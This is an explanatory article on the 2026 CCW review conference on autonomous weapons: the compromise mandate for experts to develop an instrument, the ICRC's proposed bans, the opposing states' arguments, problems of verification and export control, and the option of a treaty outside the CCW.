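A CCW review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty within a year. About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to a Reuters report relayed by Khaama Press. Accounts differ on which country did most to block it. The Guardian describes an all-night session that failed to overcome Russian objections, and Stanciuc (2026), in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*,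 also says that Russia blocked negotiations. Other reports hold the United States equally responsible. One objection was enough to block the plan, so the United States did not need to insist on its own if Russia was going to object.

The talks ended in a compromise shortly before 5 a.m. on 21 November. Some delegations had rejected the word "negotiate", so the states agreed to "develop" an instrument, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as relayed by Yeni Şafak. English-language reports use "elaborate" instead of "develop". The experts have two years, must work by consensus and will recommend whether the result should be a binding protocol.

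Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said that a binding treaty was still possible. Stop Killer Robots, a coalition of campaign groups, called it a "watered-down mandate". The talks have made a little progress since 2023. The experts may now write an instrument rather than just its elements, but its legal status remains open and the same countries can block it in 2028.

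### The arguments over a treaty

The ICRC proposes banning autonomous weapons that target people directly or whose effects users cannot sufficiently predict, and restricting the rest. Its proposal would still allow a warship's guns and, with limits on area and time, a drone that searches a military compound for launchers, but not a drone told to attack infantry. The ban on targeting people is easier to defend than a general ban, because recognising surrendering or wounded soldiers is among the hardest tasks for a detector.

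The ICRC also argues that machines should never make life-and-death decisions. This moral objection would apply even if a drone made fewer mistakes than a soldier. Stop Killer Robots stresses the urgency of agreeing rules, because the weapons are already reaching battlefields and agreement becomes harder once armies depend on them. Brazil's ambassador, Frederico Meyer, said that "technology is moving faster than diplomacy", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026).

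The United States, Russia and Israel have argued in Geneva that existing law covers autonomous weapons. They are right that it bans indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. A treaty could still settle questions that existing law leaves open, such as how large a search area may be or whether each strike counts as a separate attack. The United States adds that better sensors and guidance can spare civilians, so a broad ban might keep cruder weapons in use. This is a better argument against a ban on all autonomy than against the ICRC's proposal, which would allow many guided weapons. Military advantage also matters, and the Los Angeles Times reports that the leading developers of such weapons want fewer restrictions.

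Verification is probably the hardest problem. The Hindustan Times points out that terminal guidance and autonomous target selection can run on the same hardware, so proof that a weapon selected its own target may turn up only in wreckage after a strike. Even an inspector who read the software could not rely on the result for long, because the software can be changed. An American prototype combat aircraft, the YFQ-44A, has switched between two companies' autonomy programs in mid-flight.

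Two international export control agreements, the Missile Technology Control Regime and the Wassenaar Arrangement, don't cover autonomy software for small drones or the chips that run it. The missile regime, which 35 governments follow, is strictest on systems that can carry 500 kilograms for more than 300 kilometres, far more than a small attack drone can manage. The Wassenaar Arrangement, which has 42 members, covers some surveillance software.

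A treaty can still be useful without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectorate, yet it gives governments a clear rule to cite when they catch a violator. States could also require drones to record who set the search area, which target classes were active and what the camera showed, and treat a missing record as a breach. An army's own courts could use these records after a war, though the army would not hand them to its enemy during one.

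Supporters could negotiate a treaty outside the CCW without the countries that object, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. The United States, Russia and China joined neither treaty. The mine ban still greatly reduced production and trade, partly because buyers and banks came to avoid the weapon. That may be harder to repeat with software that also has civilian uses. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland moved to leave the mine ban because they feared Russia. An autonomous weapons treaty that Russia refused to join would put these countries under the same pressure.
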